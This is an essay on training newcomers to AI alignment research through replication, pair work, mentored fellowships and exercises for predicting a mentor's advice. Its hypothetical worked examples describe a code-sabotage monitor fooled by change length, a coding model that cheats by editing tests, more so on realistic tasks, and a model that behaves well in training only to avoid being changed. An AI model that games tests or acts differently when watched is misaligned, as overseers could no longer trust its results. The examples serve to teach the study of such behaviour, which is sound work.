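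However, by "research ability" Rahtz mostly meant coming up with interesting, feasible ideas. Rahtz does seem to have improved at choosing experiments and doubting results. It's less clear whether those gains needed eight months. A newcomer could practise the same habits on ten small replications in that time, and an AI agent could now write much of the code.

### What student replications show

In *Teaching Replication*, Frank and Saxe (2012) proposed that students replicate new research in their experimental methods courses. Boyce and colleagues report on one such course, which Frank taught at Stanford from 2011 to 2022. Each student had ten weeks to choose a published study, rebuild it, register an analysis plan, collect data and write a report.

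The average success score across the 176 replications was 49%. Where the researchers could compare effect sizes with the original, about 45% of results fell within the range predicted from the original study, when 95% should have. The typical effect was 0.28 standard deviations, down from 0.61 in the original studies.

These figures reflect both the papers and the conditions under which students tried to repeat them, so they don't show that half of the original findings were false. Students had small budgets, and the typical replication had 86% as many participants as the original. Many students moved a laboratory study online. *Conducting inter-institutional collaborative replication studies as student projects* (Murphy and Greene, 2023) discusses having students at different institutions work on a replication together, which should make larger samples easier to collect.

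The study contains much less about the students. They generally expected their replications to succeed, so many were probably surprised, and that may have made them more sceptical of published work. But nobody tested their judgment before and after the course, or compared them with students who had spent ten weeks reading. Boyce and colleagues believe replication is a good way to teach experimental methods. One of them taught the course and the other two took it, so they know it well but aren't neutral.

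The results also weaken the argument that a known answer tells learners when they have made a mistake. In many of the failed replications, perhaps most, the cause was unclear, so the student couldn't tell whether they had done anything wrong. Newcomers who want clear feedback should look for results that are likely to hold up. In this course, the average score was 65% for studies in which each participant experienced every condition and 36% for studies that compared separate groups. Studies with larger original effects also did better. The nearest equivalent in AI research is probably a large effect tested on several models.

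Machine learning has a similar exercise, the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018 and invites people, many of them students, to test the main claims of recent papers. Its published reports often confirm some of a paper's claims and not others. Like the psychology results, these reports are useful for judging papers but don't measure what the participants learned. The participants' later careers would also be poor evidence of that, because people who choose to take part may already differ from those who don't.

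A direct test wouldn't be difficult, but no one seems to have run one yet. Researchers could randomly assign newcomers to 20 hours of either replication or active reading, then have them all look for an error planted in an unfamiliar analysis.

### Replicating an argument

Much of alignment theory consists of arguments, with no experiment to rerun. The closest equivalent to replication is explaining someone else's argument well enough to extend it. Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, built a program around this exercise in 2021 with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI). The program later became MATS.

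The first stage was a paid six-week trial at ten hours a week. Participants worked through Hubinger's reading list, then each chose a piece of research from Hubinger's selection, usually an Alignment Forum post, and wrote a summary and extension of it for publication. Hubinger judged the results and decided who would continue. In the second stage, participants spent two months on an open problem from Hubinger's list, alone or in a team. According to *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline*, 14 people took part in the first stage, and each met Hubinger for half an hour a week. Half of them continued and met Hubinger for an hour a week each, so individual meetings took seven hours a week in both stages.

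In those interviews, Hubinger argued that newcomers need a mental model of AI and its risks, and that the easiest way to get one is to copy somebody else's. Reading isn't enough, because they have to be able to test the model and see how it responds.

A newcomer can take the argument that an AI system might behave well during training only to avoid being changed, and list its assumptions, for instance that the system has goals reaching beyond the current task and can tell training from real use. Then they drop one assumption and work out what follows. If the system can't tell training from real use, it might behave well all the time or act on a guess, and the newcomer has to say which and why. This exercise is the counterpart of running the induction test on a one-layer model.

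A wrong summary is harder to detect than a wrong number, though, because people can write a fluent summary of an argument they don't understand, and it takes a knowledgeable reader to notice. Publishing the summaries helped, since SERI invited comments from the forum's readers. A newcomer working alone could close the paper and try to reconstruct the argument or proof from memory, which would at least show them where they get stuck.

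SERI published no comparison between people who wrote summaries and people who only read. For the next round, in 2022, it planned four weeks of reading and discussion, a two-week research sprint with a mentor, and eight weeks of full-time research. When it announced this plan, SERI said it believed that working one-to-one with a mentor was the best and quickest way to learn alignment theory, and that a reading curriculum alone was worse for many people. The organizers had already seen one group go through the program, so their view has some weight, but they gave no data.

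### What replication leaves out

Replication gives newcomers a lot of practice at running experiments and doubting results, including their own. When their results don't match the published ones, they also choose experiments to find out why. But they don't choose the question, and they know roughly when to stop because they have the published answer.

Olsson and colleagues had to choose their own hypothesis and decide what evidence would be enough to support it. They had found induction heads in very small models and suspected that the same mechanism might explain most of how larger models learn from their context. To test this, they analysed 34 models and switched off attention heads more than 50,000 times, but they still rated their evidence for the main claim in large models as only medium and correlational. A newcomer who finds head 5 in layer 5 in an afternoon doesn't have to make either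 decision.

They can get a little closer by choosing the extension themselves. After matching the result, the newcomer could list three possible changes, note who would care about each answer, and show the list to a mentor before trying any of them. Rahtz recommends something similar for people who want to improve at both engineering and research, which is to extend a paper that interests them and comes with clean code. Reusing the code gives them less practice at debugging but more time to work out what to try.

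## Working in pairs

When a newcomer finishes a replication and shows a mentor three possible extensions, the mentor can give an opinion on them but doesn't know how the newcomer came up with them. In pairing, the newcomer can hear an experienced partner's doubts about an experiment before anyone runs it, and the partner can notice mistakes in the newcomer's reasoning while they are still easy to correct.

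The best evidence on pairing comes from software development, where researchers have run many experiments. Most of these experiments measured how well pairs worked together rather than how much each partner could do alone afterwards.

### A paired session

Programmers call the person at the keyboard the driver and the other person the navigator. The driver writes the next few lines of code, or the next instruction to an AI agent. The navigator thinks about whether the whole approach will work, what the pair hasn't tested yet, and whether there is a simpler way.

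Suppose a senior researcher and a newcomer are testing a monitor, a language model that reads another model's code and rates how likely it is to contain sabotage. They have 100 code changes that contain a backdoor (a deliberate security hole) and 100 clean ones. They set aside 90 minutes and agree to check only whether the monitor can tell the two sets apart.

The newcomer drives first. The monitor flags 88 of the backdoored changes and only 6 of the clean ones. The newcomer says this looks like a success and suggests trying a second monitor. The senior researcher asks what else differs between the two sets. The newcomer isn't sure and prints the average lengths, which are 60 lines for the backdoored changes and 25 for the clean ones. A rule that flagged everything over 40 lines, with no AI involved, would catch 81 of the backdoors and flag 9 clean changes.

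They swap seats, and the senior researcher plans the next experiment aloud. One option is to shorten the backdoored changes, but that might make the backdoors easier to spot. Finding 100 clean changes that are as long as the backdoored ones seems safer. Before running the test, each writes down how many of the long clean changes they think the monitor will flag. The newcomer guesses 10 and the senior researcher 40. The monitor flags 34, so it was relying partly on length.

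The pair keep swapping every 20 to 30 minutes, or whenever a result comes in, and review their decisions in the last ten minutes. The newcomer's first idea was to try a second monitor, which would probably have had the same problem. Reading five examples from each set at the start would have shown the difference in length within minutes.

Swapping roles matters because the navigator makes most of the decisions that require research judgment. A newcomer who types for the whole session gets practice at coding but little at making those decisions.

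### Cognitive apprenticeship

An apprentice tailor can watch a master cut cloth, but a newcomer to research can't see a senior researcher decide that a result looks too good. Collins, Brown and Newman (1989), in *Cognitive Apprenticeship*, proposed teaching mental skills the way people have long taught crafts, which requires experts to do some of their thinking out loud. They describe six methods, and all of them could be part of the work on the monitor:

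- Modelling means that the expert does the task while explaining it. The senior researcher does this when planning the second test, and mentions the rejected option as well as the chosen one.
- Coaching means watching the learner work and offering hints and feedback. Asking what else differs between the two sets is a hint, whereas telling the newcomer to check the lengths would make the decision for them.
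- Scaffolding could be a card with questions to ask after every result, such as how well a trivial rule would do, which the newcomer gives up after a few sessions.
- Articulation means that the learner puts their reasoning into words. When the newcomer has to explain why a second monitor is the natural next step, both partners can hear that the explanation assumes the first result was sound.
- Reflection means comparing one's own thinking with an expert's. The newcomer puts their guess of 10 next to the guess of 40 and works out what the senior researcher had noticed.
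- Exploration means that learners set their own problems. The following week, the newcomer might ask whether reassuring comments in the code lower the monitor's rating, and design that test alone.

Collins and colleagues call modelling, coaching and scaffolding the core of the approach. Exploration is the only one of the six methods in which the newcomer chooses the question, and it happens mostly after the paired session. Pairing is therefore better for teaching people to design experiments and doubt results than for teaching them to choose a project.

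One of their main examples is Alan Schoenfeld, who taught mathematical problem solving to college students. He challenged the students to find difficult problems and offered to try one at the start of each class. Some were hard enough that the students saw him get stuck.

In one demonstration, Schoenfeld takes two polynomials with the same coefficients in opposite orders and asks how their roots, the values of *x* that make them zero, are related. A simple case is

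*P*(*x*) = *x*² + 5*x* + 6 and *Q*(*x*) = 6*x*² + 5*x* + 1

Schoenfeld begins with the general quadratic formula, which looks suggestive but leads nowhere, and then tries easy cases like this one. *P* has roots −2 and −3, and *Q* has roots −1/2 and −1/3, so perhaps the roots of *Q* are always the reciprocals of the roots of *P*. Proving this by factoring looks messy. Schoenfeld stops, goes back to what it means to be a root, and finds a short argument. If *r* is a root of *P*, and *n* is the highest power of *x*, then

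*Q*(1/*r*) = *P*(*r*)/*r*ⁿ = 0

(The last coefficient of *P* can't be zero, so *r* isn't zero either.) The students most need to see the formula that didn't help, the easy examples and the decision to start again, but the finished proof leaves these out. Schoenfeld therefore ends with a post-mortem, pointing out the two moves that mattered: trying simple cases and returning to the definition.

When students worked in small groups, Schoenfeld typically asked what they were doing, why they were doing it, and how it would help them find a solution. Over time the students began to expect these questions and ask them of themselves. A senior researcher could ask the same questions of a newcomer who wants to try a second monitor.

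Collins and colleagues proposed a framework but did not test it, and they write that how people acquire such strategies is poorly understood. Some of the teaching they drew on did have measurable effects. In one study of children's writing, a teacher planned difficult assignments aloud using cue cards. Children taught this way reflected more while planning, even once they no longer had the cards. Pairing is supposed to produce this kind of lasting change, but planning an essay is very different from planning an experiment.

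### Choosing a partner

A senior researcher and a newcomer can use most of the six methods in one session, but the senior partner has to be there the whole time, so these sessions are best saved for decisions that are hard to explain in writing. The newcomer will probably learn more from an hour choosing the next experiment than from an hour looking for a missing bracket.

Two newcomers have no expert to imitate, but they have to explain themselves to each other. Collins and colleagues argue that people working in a group have to discuss the alternatives before choosing one, and that different members naturally take on the roles of proposing ideas, criticising them and keeping the work on track. A learner eventually has to do all three alone. Seeing somebody else struggle also reassures people who suspect they alone find the work hard.

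Watching a senior researcher at work provides modelling and little else. It takes little of the researcher's time per viewer, because thirty people can watch one session and thousands can watch a recording. Viewers can pause a recording to predict each decision, as in active reading, and they see the dead ends that papers leave out. For a newcomer without a mentor, it may be the best substitute for pairing. Its main weakness is that nobody notices when a viewer has misunderstood. At a live session, people can ask questions, and the researcher can't edit out time spent on bad ideas.

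### Nanda's training phase

In the winter of 2023–24, the training phase of Neel Nanda's MATS stream combined two of these arrangements, live research sessions and newcomers working in pairs. Thirty people entered the phase, which was remote. For the first three weeks, they watched Nanda do research live, attended lectures, brainstormed open problems, and discussed papers and whether interpretability was useful. They also worked on research challenges together, with a lot of pair programming.

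They then spent two weeks on a research sprint in pairs. Nanda chose ten people for the main program, mostly based on the sprints. The successful pairs continued their sprint projects there, so they didn't have to start again with a new question and partner.

The order is sensible because trainees saw an expert make decisions before making their own. They then made decisions with a partner for long enough to see how a small project turned out. Nanda spent most of his time on activities that many people could attend at once.

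Trainees seem to have valued the phase. Some chose to audit it even though they could not go on to the main program. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, which announced a later round that kept the two-week paired sprint, Nanda reports that the median participant rated the phase as 1.5 to 2.5 times as good as how they would otherwise have spent the time. But these are opinions from people who had competed for a place, and nobody compared them with similar people who spent five weeks reading or working alone.

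Paired work also makes it hard to judge what each person contributed. If one partner chose every experiment and the other wrote the code, their write-up might look the same as one by two people who shared the decisions. A mentor could ask each partner separately why the pair dropped an idea, or have them swap partners halfway through.

### Pair programming experiments

*The effectiveness of pair programming* (Hannay, Dyba and colleagues, 2009) combined experiments that compared pairs with people working alone. Pairs did better work and finished sooner, but used more working hours in total. The effect on quality was small (conventionally around 0.2 standard deviations), and the effects on time and total effort were medium (around 0.5). Results varied a lot between experiments, and there were signs that journals had favoured positive results, so the true benefits may be smaller. Pairs tended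 to be faster on simple tasks and to produce better solutions on complex ones.

Three of the four researchers behind that analysis had also worked on an unusually large experiment with professionals. In *Evaluating Pair Programming with Respect to System Complexity and Programmer Expertise*, Arisholm, Gallis and colleagues (2007) hired 295 Java consultants in Norway, Sweden and the UK for one day each. Ninety-nine worked alone and the rest formed 98 pairs. All of them made changes to one of two versions of a coffee machine's software. In the simpler version, one component made most of the decisions. The more complex version spread the decisions over many small components, a design that experts often consider more elegant but beginners find hard to follow.

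Overall, pairs took 8% less time than individuals, but because two people were working, each task took 84% more total working hours. Pairs produced 7% more correct solutions, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. On the complex version, however, they produced 48% more.

The averages hide large differences by seniority, which Arisholm (2008), in *Experiments on Object-Oriented Analysis and Design*, sets out in a lecture. The figures compare pairs with individuals of the same seniority:

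| | Time taken | Total effort | Correct solutions, simpler version | Correct solutions, complex version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juniors | +5% | +111% | +32% | +149% |
| Intermediates | −28% | +43% | −29% | +92% |
| Seniors | −9% | +83% | −13% | −2% |

Pairs of juniors got far more right on the complex version, while pairs of seniors gained almost nothing for nearly twice the effort. Arisholm attributes the juniors' difficulty to novices tracing code step by step in their heads, which is harder when the steps are scattered. A partner can presumably keep track of some of the steps.

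This is encouraging for two newcomers working on something difficult, but the figure of 149% is shaky. Only 25 pairs of juniors took part, with about a dozen working on each version. The comparison also wasn't fully random, because the individuals did the tasks in 2001–02 and the pairs in 2004–05. Arisholm and colleagues used an initial test task to adjust for differences in skill.

More importantly, they measured output during pairing. Nobody gave the juniors a new problem to do alone the next day, so we don't know whether they learned anything. A pair can also beat the average individual because the stronger partner does the work.

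University courses come closer to measuring what people retain, since students usually sit exams alone. *A meta-analysis of pair-programming in computer programming courses* (2017) combined 28 results covering 3,308 students. Pairing had positive effects on assignments, exams and pass rates, but not on attitudes. The exam results suggest that students who pair learn at least as much as those who work alone. These courses compared pairing with programming alone, so they provide no evidence on how it compares with active reading.

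### Sales agents who talked for four weeks

The best evidence that people keep what they learn from a partner comes from a call centre. *Workplace Knowledge Flows* (Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 653 agents selling television, phone and internet packages were randomly paired for four weeks, some with the same partner throughout and others with a new one each week. The firm assigned calls at random, so differences in revenue per call mostly reflected how well agents sold. An agent at the 75th percentile brought in about 48% more revenue per call than one at the 25th.

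The researchers split the agents into four groups according to their manager. One group had structured meetings. Each agent filled in a worksheet about their performance that week, such as their hardest call and how they could have handled it better. They then asked their partner the same questions and wrote down the partner's advice. Agents who handed in the worksheet got a free lunch with their partner later in the week, where they had more points to discuss. In a second group, agents could win prizes worth about $50 if their pair's joint sales rose. A third had both the meetings and the prizes. The control group had partners and could see their joint scores on a screen, but had no worksheets or prizes.

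Revenue per call rose by 24% with the meetings and 13% with the prizes alone. Adding prizes to the meetings made little difference. Over the 20 weeks after the experiment, agents who had only the meetings still sold 18% to 23% more than the control groups, while the gains from prizes alone disappeared. The published version of *Workplace Knowledge Flows* gives a more cautious average gain from the meetings of over 15%.

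During the four weeks, the meetings raised revenue per call by about $12 for agents with a weaker partner and about $23 for those with a stronger one, from a baseline of around $61. Weaker agents paired with strong ones gained the most, and the strong agents' own sales held steady. Most worksheets recorded specific sales techniques, while others contained only encouragement, such as advice to stay positive. The agents who wrote down techniques had the largest lasting gains.

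This experiment measured how well people sold alone after the pairing ended. But managers thought some partners kept asking each other questions after the formal meetings stopped, so part of the lasting gain may have come from continued help.

Two limitations matter when applying the result to research. An agent took about 62 calls a week and could try out advice the same afternoon, whereas advice about which research question to choose may take months to test. The meetings are therefore better evidence for teaching skills with fast feedback, such as checking a dataset for obvious differences. The firm also never gave everyone a written list of the best sellers' techniques. That might have worked just as well, so the experiment doesn't show that talking works better than reading.

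The sales experiment shows that having a partner isn't enough. Agents in the control group had partners and were free to talk, but their sales didn't change. One agent told the researchers that an "intimidation factor" had kept her from asking colleagues for help, and that the meetings gave her an excuse to talk to one of the company's best sellers. The new Microsoft developers who stayed stuck without saying so may have had a similar problem. A research team that gives each newcomer a buddy should probably also give each pair a meeting time and something specific to discuss. The partners could fill in a worksheet on which decision was hardest that week, what each would now do differently, and what the other would have tried.

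### How pairing goes wrong

Senior partners often take over because they can see the answer and the newcomer is slow. Within ten minutes, the senior partner is typing and the newcomer is watching. The work gets done, so both may think the session went well, but the newcomer would have been better off with a recording, because they could have paused it. The simplest fix is for the newcomer to type for the first half of the session and propose each next step before the senior partner comments. If the newcomer is stuck, the senior partner can wait a minute before giving a hint, and give the answer only if the hint doesn't help. The senior partner should just fix problems that have nothing to do with research judgment, such as a broken software installation.

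Newcomers may also agree without understanding. Asking whether something makes sense is nearly useless, since a newcomer who is intimidated or mistakenly thinks they follow will say yes. A prediction is harder to fake, so after the length-matched test, the senior researcher could ask how well the monitor would detect backdoored changes of only 20 lines. A newcomer who has understood will expect it to miss more of them, while one who hasn't will probably guess that it still catches 88. The senior researcher could also have the newcomer do the next similar step alone and talk it through afterwards.

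Two novices are good at catching each other's slips, such as a wrong variable name, but much worse at catching a mistake that both would make. Suppose each has a 70% chance of overlooking the difference in length. If their chances were independent, both would overlook it 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so pairing would help a lot. But if they learned from the same tutorials and neither has heard of checking a trivial rule first, both will overlook it nearly 70% of the time. Each will also feel surer of the result because the other agreed with it.

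A pair can also become careless because two people have already looked at the work. Vanhanen and Lassenius had three teams of pairs and two teams of individuals do the same 400-hour software project. The pairs wrote code with fewer defects, but they tested the whole system less carefully and delivered more defects. Five teams is a very small sample, but the same thing could easily happen in research. Two people who have discussed every step might decide they don't need to rerun the experiment.

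Discussion doesn't reliably fix shared errors either. When the safety researchers in *TASTE* discussed their disagreements about research proposals in pairs, overall agreement didn't improve. Two newcomers can protect themselves by writing down their predictions separately before they talk, so that they notice any disagreement while it is still useful. They can also test their method on a case with a known answer. For example, they could give the monitor 20 clean changes padded with harmless extra lines. If the ratings rise, they will find the problem even though neither of them had thought of it. For choices that no quick test can check, such as whether the question is worth a month of work, they need to show their plan to someone more experienced.

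## Weekly supervision by a mentor

An apprentice sees the same mentor every week for months, acts on the mentor's advice and returns with the results, so both learn whether the advice was good. Two newcomers who show their plan to someone more experienced get one opinion and go back to work.

Most public information about how this works in alignment comes from fellowships, which pay newcomers to do research full-time under a mentor.

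### Three fellowships

Since late 2021, 631 researchers have taken part in MATS. In 2026 MATS moved to three cohorts a year. The latest cohort lasted ten weeks and ended on December 4, and the next starts on January 19, 2027 and lasts twelve weeks. MATS will pay fellows in the next cohort $6,400 a month and cover their housing, meals and travel. They can spend up to $16,000 a month on computing if their work is technical, or $8,000 if it isn't. MATS's *Summer 2026* page lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors for that summer's cohort, which was the largest up to then. That is 1.2 fellows per mentor, though some mentors share fellows and others take several.

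The Anthropic Fellows Program lasts four months. In the listing for its July 2026 cohort, Anthropic (2026) offers fellows $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing. Fellows mostly use tools available outside the company, such as open models, and aim to publish something at the end.

LASR Labs, a London program, puts participants in teams of three or four, and each team has one supervisor. It contrasts itself with programs built around individual mentorship or open-ended exploration, because every team works towards a paper from the start.

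| | MATS, winter 2027 | Anthropic Fellows, July 2026 | LASR Labs, winter 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 weeks | 4 months | 13 weeks |
| Pay | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | $3,850 a week (about $16,700 a month), plus benefits | £15,000 in total, plus food, office space and flights |
| Choosing a project | Depends on the mentor | Project selection and mentor matching | A week of comparing projects, then matching into teams |
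| Expected result | A research plan and a presentation | A public output, such as a paper | A submitted paper |

A team can do more careful work in three months than one person can, and its members have to defend their ideas to each other. But each member makes fewer of the decisions, and a team that has promised a paper by a set date will find it harder to drop a bad question as that date approaches.

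### Choosing the project

MATS groups its mentors into streams, each with its own research agenda, and applicants choose streams before they arrive. How much say they then have over their project depends on the mentor, according to the descriptions on MATS's *Autumn 2026* page. In a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors assign the direction and leave the tactics to the fellow. Several other mentors offer a short list of projects and discuss which one would suit the fellow best. One biosecurity mentor lets fellows propose almost anything in the area and try several projects in the first week, but has to agree that the final choice is useful and feasible.

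The stream run by Anthropic's mentors starts with a pitch session. In summer 2026, according to MATS, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organisations were to describe projects they wanted to supervise. Fellows have about a week to try some of the projects and look for reasons they might fail, before saying which they prefer. From the second week, each fellow works on an assigned project, and the person who pitched it becomes their primary mentor. Other researchers can join as co-mentors.

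LASR Labs also spends its first week on this decision. Staff help participants learn about and criticise a handful of projects. LASR Labs's reason is that two equally well-executed projects can differ enormously in how much they matter.

Both arrangements let a newcomer compare many questions that experienced researchers consider worth months of work, which few people get to do on their own. Picking from questions that somebody else wrote is probably right for a first long project, but it means that a fellow can finish the program without having come up with one of their own.

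### The working week

Fellows at MATS can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. At the Alignment Research Center, a small theory group, two or three hours is fairly common for MATS fellows. One biosecurity mentor prefers to meet for half an hour every Monday and Thursday. Turner and Cloud, who run a stream together, offer each fellow about 45 minutes with Turner, a team lunch and occasional meetings with Cloud.

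Mentors also differ in how they use the time. In an AI control stream, which studies how to keep untrusted models from doing harm, the mentor goes through the fellow's research log. Reading the log takes longer than hearing a summary, but the mentor sees experiments that the fellow would have left out as unimportant. Some mentors meet their fellows as a group. Fellows then get less advice on their own projects, but they hear the advice given to others and can try to guess it before the mentor speaks.

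Fellows message their mentors about decisions that can't wait for the weekly meeting. Most mentors reply on Slack within a day or two, so a fellow who gets a strange result the day after a meeting doesn't have to spend six days investigating it before the next one. Mentors also limit what they help with. The biosecurity mentor who meets fellows twice a week, for example, answers conceptual questions but will not debug code. For longer feedback, the mentors of a stream on physical defences against pathogens recommend comments in a shared document, where the fellow can reread the reasons later.

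Mentors' comments on a paper are most useful before much of it is written. Nanda recommends asking for them when the paper is still a bullet-point outline with one to three main claims and the evidence for each. If a mentor thinks a claim is weak, they can say so in a minute, and the fellow loses at most an afternoon's work. Writing also tends to reveal missing experiments, so fellows should write the outline while there is still time to run them. MATS traditionally asks for a research plan midway through the program, which makes fellows do some of this thinking early.

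### Changing direction and gaining independence

Nanda thinks one of the most valuable things a mentor does is push a fellow to change direction. A fellow who has spent five weeks on an idea is more attached to it than a mentor who has spent five hours on it. For projects of this size, Nanda suggests trying a different approach after five hours without learning anything new, and seriously considering a different project after two days.

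Fellows get little practice at deciding when to stop a project if the mentor always decides. In Anthropic's stream at MATS, the primary mentor is the main decision-maker on key milestones, which protects the project but could easily leave the fellow waiting for instructions. A fellow can avoid this by sending the mentor a recommendation to continue or stop, with the reason, before the meeting.

After the main program, fellows can apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months, and MATS accepts more than 80% of applicants. It bases the decision on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's work. It expects fellows to work with a lot of autonomy by then. In January 2026, MATS estimated that about 75% of fellows continue, and that the extension makes up around 60% of fellows' total time with MATS. So for most fellows the apprenticeship lasts nine months or more, which may be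 long enough to see whether anybody uses their first result.

For people ready to pursue an agenda of their own, MATS has also launched a residency of 6 to 24 months.

MATS lets mentors decide how quickly to hand research decisions over to the fellow. In one sensible schedule, the mentor would supply the question at the start and the fellow would design the experiments. By the third month, the fellow would propose any change of direction. In the extension, the fellow would bring several candidate questions and ask the mentor only for comments.

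### Predicting the mentor's advice

Following good advice gives a fellow a better project, but not necessarily better judgment. Nanda tries to provide both, by advising fellows on their projects and helping them develop their own judgment. A mentor can apply in minutes judgment that took years to acquire, so even a short weekly meeting can improve a project a lot. Nanda was surprised by how much difference these meetings made.

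To explain how fellows can build their own, Nanda compares a mentor's answers to labelled training data. A developer can train an image classifier by showing it a picture, letting it guess "cat", and immediately giving it the right label. In reinforcement learning, the reward may come long after the actions that earned it, so it is hard to tell which one deserved the credit. Research without a mentor is more like reinforcement learning. With a mentor, a fellow can get a label for each decision by the end of the meeting, as long as they have made a guess. The method has four steps:

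1. Before the meeting, the fellow writes down their questions, along with the answer they expect to each and the reason they expect the mentor to give.
2. They ask the questions without revealing their predictions.
3. Wherever the mentor's answer differs, they ask what led to it. It may be a fact the fellow didn't know, or a rule of thumb they can use again.
4. They put the mentor's reasoning into their own words and ask what they have missed. Nanda counts this among the most effective ways of learning from other people.

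Mentors also ask questions that the fellow didn't see coming, and it's worth asking what prompted those.

A fellow who makes five predictions a week can compare 60 of them with the mentor's answers in twelve weeks, during which they might choose only one research question. But the number of correct predictions can be misleading, so the fellow's reasons have to match the mentor's too. If a mentor advises against 80% of the experiments that fellows suggest, a fellow who always predicts "no" will be right 80% of the time without understanding why.

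The method is based on Nanda's experience of supervising people, and nobody seems to have tested whether fellows who make predictions improve faster than fellows who just ask. It takes about 15 minutes a week, so even a small benefit would make it worthwhile.

### An example of a meeting

Suppose a fellow in the fifth week of a project wants to know whether a coding model cheats less when it suspects it is being tested. Cheating means editing the tests so that broken code passes. The fellow has 200 tasks, each with a toy version that has obviously artificial files and a realistic version that looks like part of a real software project. The model cheats on 24 of the toy tasks (12%) and 42 of the realistic ones (21%).

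The day before the meeting, the fellow sends the mentor a page with these results and three questions. They keep their predictions to themselves.

| Question | Fellow's prediction | Mentor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the gap solid enough to start writing up? | Yes, because chance would produce one this large less than 2% of the time | No, because the realistic tasks may simply be harder |
| Should I test a second model now? | No, because it would use up the computing budget | No, because it wouldn't show what causes the gap |
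| Would people who design safety tests care about the answer? | Yes, very much | Probably, but ask one of them |

After getting the first answer wrong, the fellow asks what made the mentor consider the task's difficulty. The mentor explains that models often cheat when they can't solve a task honestly, so whenever cheating rises, the mentor checks whether the task got harder. The fellow can apply this rule of thumb to other projects.

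The fellow then tries to paraphrase, and says they need to rewrite the realistic tasks to make them easier. The mentor says this would work but take a week. The fellow could instead block access to the tests, see which tasks the model solves honestly in both versions, and compare cheating on those tasks alone. Without the paraphrase, the fellow would have left understanding the problem but planning a slower fix than necessary.

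On the second question, the fellow predicted the right answer for the wrong reason. If they had compared only the answers, they would have counted the prediction as a success, and they might have run the uninformative experiment the next time there was money left in the budget.

The mentor said they were unsure about the third question, so the fellow should give that answer less weight and talk to someone who designs such tests.

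Two days later, the fellow reports that the model can solve 110 of the tasks honestly in both versions. It cheated on 9 of those in the toy version and 11 in the realistic one. The gap has nearly disappeared, but 110 tasks are too few to be sure. The fellow recommends adding 300 more solvable tasks, enough to detect a gap of nine percentage points, and dropping the question if the gap stays below three points. The mentor agrees. By the next meeting, the fellow will also know whether the mentor's suspicion about difficulty was correct.

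### Olah's exercises

Fellows can also practise choosing research questions with a mentor's help. *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), a rough note by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, suggests five exercises. In the first, the learner writes a list of research ideas and a mentor they respect rates each from 1 to 10. The learner thinks about the ratings they disagree with and then discusses them with the mentor.

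Nanda recommends a list of at least 20 ideas and says learners should rate them before seeing the mentor's ratings. If, for example, the ratings differ by three points or more on four ideas, the meeting can be about those four.

The other exercises need less of a mentor's time:

- When somebody else tries an idea the learner once had, the learner compares the outcome with what they expected. Anyone who brainstorms a lot will have tens or hundreds of ideas for each one they try, so this happens fairly often.
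- The learner interviews researchers about why they work on the problems they do. Students often use a meeting with a visiting researcher to pitch their own project, and Olah suspects they would learn more by asking how the visitor picks problems.
- They read the history of science and consider why some people worked on important questions that their contemporaries ignored.
- They ask how their own research community has been wrong over the past few years, and try to state the strongest version of a rival group's view.

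Olah warns that this kind of feedback is generally worse than the feedback from carrying out an idea. The hope is to get orders of magnitude more of it. Whether that's a good trade depends on how the ratings go wrong. Suppose a mentor's rating *r* is made up of three parts:

*r* = *q* + *b* + *e*

Here *q* is how good the idea really is, *b* is the mentor's consistent bias for or against ideas of that kind, and *e* is random error, such as from a bad mood or a misreading. Averaging over 20 ideas of the same kind typically reduces the random error to less than a quarter of its size in a single rating, but *b* stays the same size however many ideas the mentor rates. If a mentor rates every theoretical idea two points too low, a diligent learner will come to predict the mentor's ratings very well and will also undervalue theory by two points. The learner can discover this by carrying out an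 idea or by asking a mentor with different biases.

### Mentors with poor judgment

Some mentors are biased in this way, and others are not very good at choosing research. Nanda says many mentors are not great researchers, or have judgment that doesn't suit their mentee's field. Newcomers will find this hard to notice, since they want a mentor partly because they can't yet tell good research from bad.

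Some researchers go further and advise ignoring mentors altogether. In replies that Olah collected in *Research Taste Exercises*, Christian Szegedy, a machine learning researcher, blamed most of his research errors on listening to criticism from respected mentors, and said that most of his best work was on ideas that everyone had initially called useless or uninteresting. Sergey Gorbunov, another computer scientist, told junior researchers not to listen to their advisers, because established researchers have agendas of their own and graduate school is the one place where people can fail as often as they need to. (Gorbunov noticed that the advice also applies to itself.)

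Olah saw a lot of truth in Szegedy's comment but pointed to survivorship bias. Researchers who ignored their mentors and turned out to be right have successful careers and get asked for advice, while those who were wrong are much less likely to be asked. Olah also suspected that many doctoral students would find it very hard to set their own agenda from the start, though others would thrive.

This seems right for most people in their first few months. Fellows can also track how good the advice is. The fellow in the example will learn within days whether the mentor was right about difficulty, and after ten such cases will have some idea of how far to trust the mentor on experiments. These cases are weaker evidence of the mentor's judgment of research questions. To assess that, the fellow can look at what the mentor chose to work on three years ago and whether anybody still uses it.

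A mentor with good judgment may also have different interests from the student. Olah describes students who change their ideas until their adviser will accept them and end up with a compromise that suits nobody. He suggests either moving to another group or adopting the group's interests for a while and trying to choose good projects within them. In a twelve-week fellowship, the second is usually the only practical option.

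### Copied blind spots

Predicting a mentor's answers trains people to think like the mentor, including where the mentor is wrong. Olah notes that collaborators and advisers probably shape much of a researcher's taste. If 100 mentors share a mistaken belief about which problems matter, a program that trains hundreds of people a year will spread it quickly.

According to *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core*, a post on the Alignment Forum, the most important technical problems tend to be hard for outsiders to recognise as important, so they attract less mentorship, less funding and fewer collaborators. It recommends against deferring to others, and asks people who must defer at the start to do it gracefully. If the post is right about mentorship, apprenticeship pulls newcomers towards problems that already have more people working on them. This is hard to check, because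 people disagree about which problems are important. Less established areas do have some mentors, since MATS has had streams on the foundations of agency and on mathematical explanations of neural networks, but most newcomers will find it easier to get supervision in an established area.

Some mentors deliberately give little feedback on specific ideas so that their mentees don't get used to deferring. This protects independence, but mentees lose most of the judgments that make a mentor useful. It seems better to have mentees commit to an answer before hearing the mentor's, because they then have their own opinion to defend. Some mentors do seem to give useful feedback while preserving independence. One former fellow of Turner and Cloud reports learning to form opinions about alignment and test them by experiment, though mentors choose which testimonials to publish.

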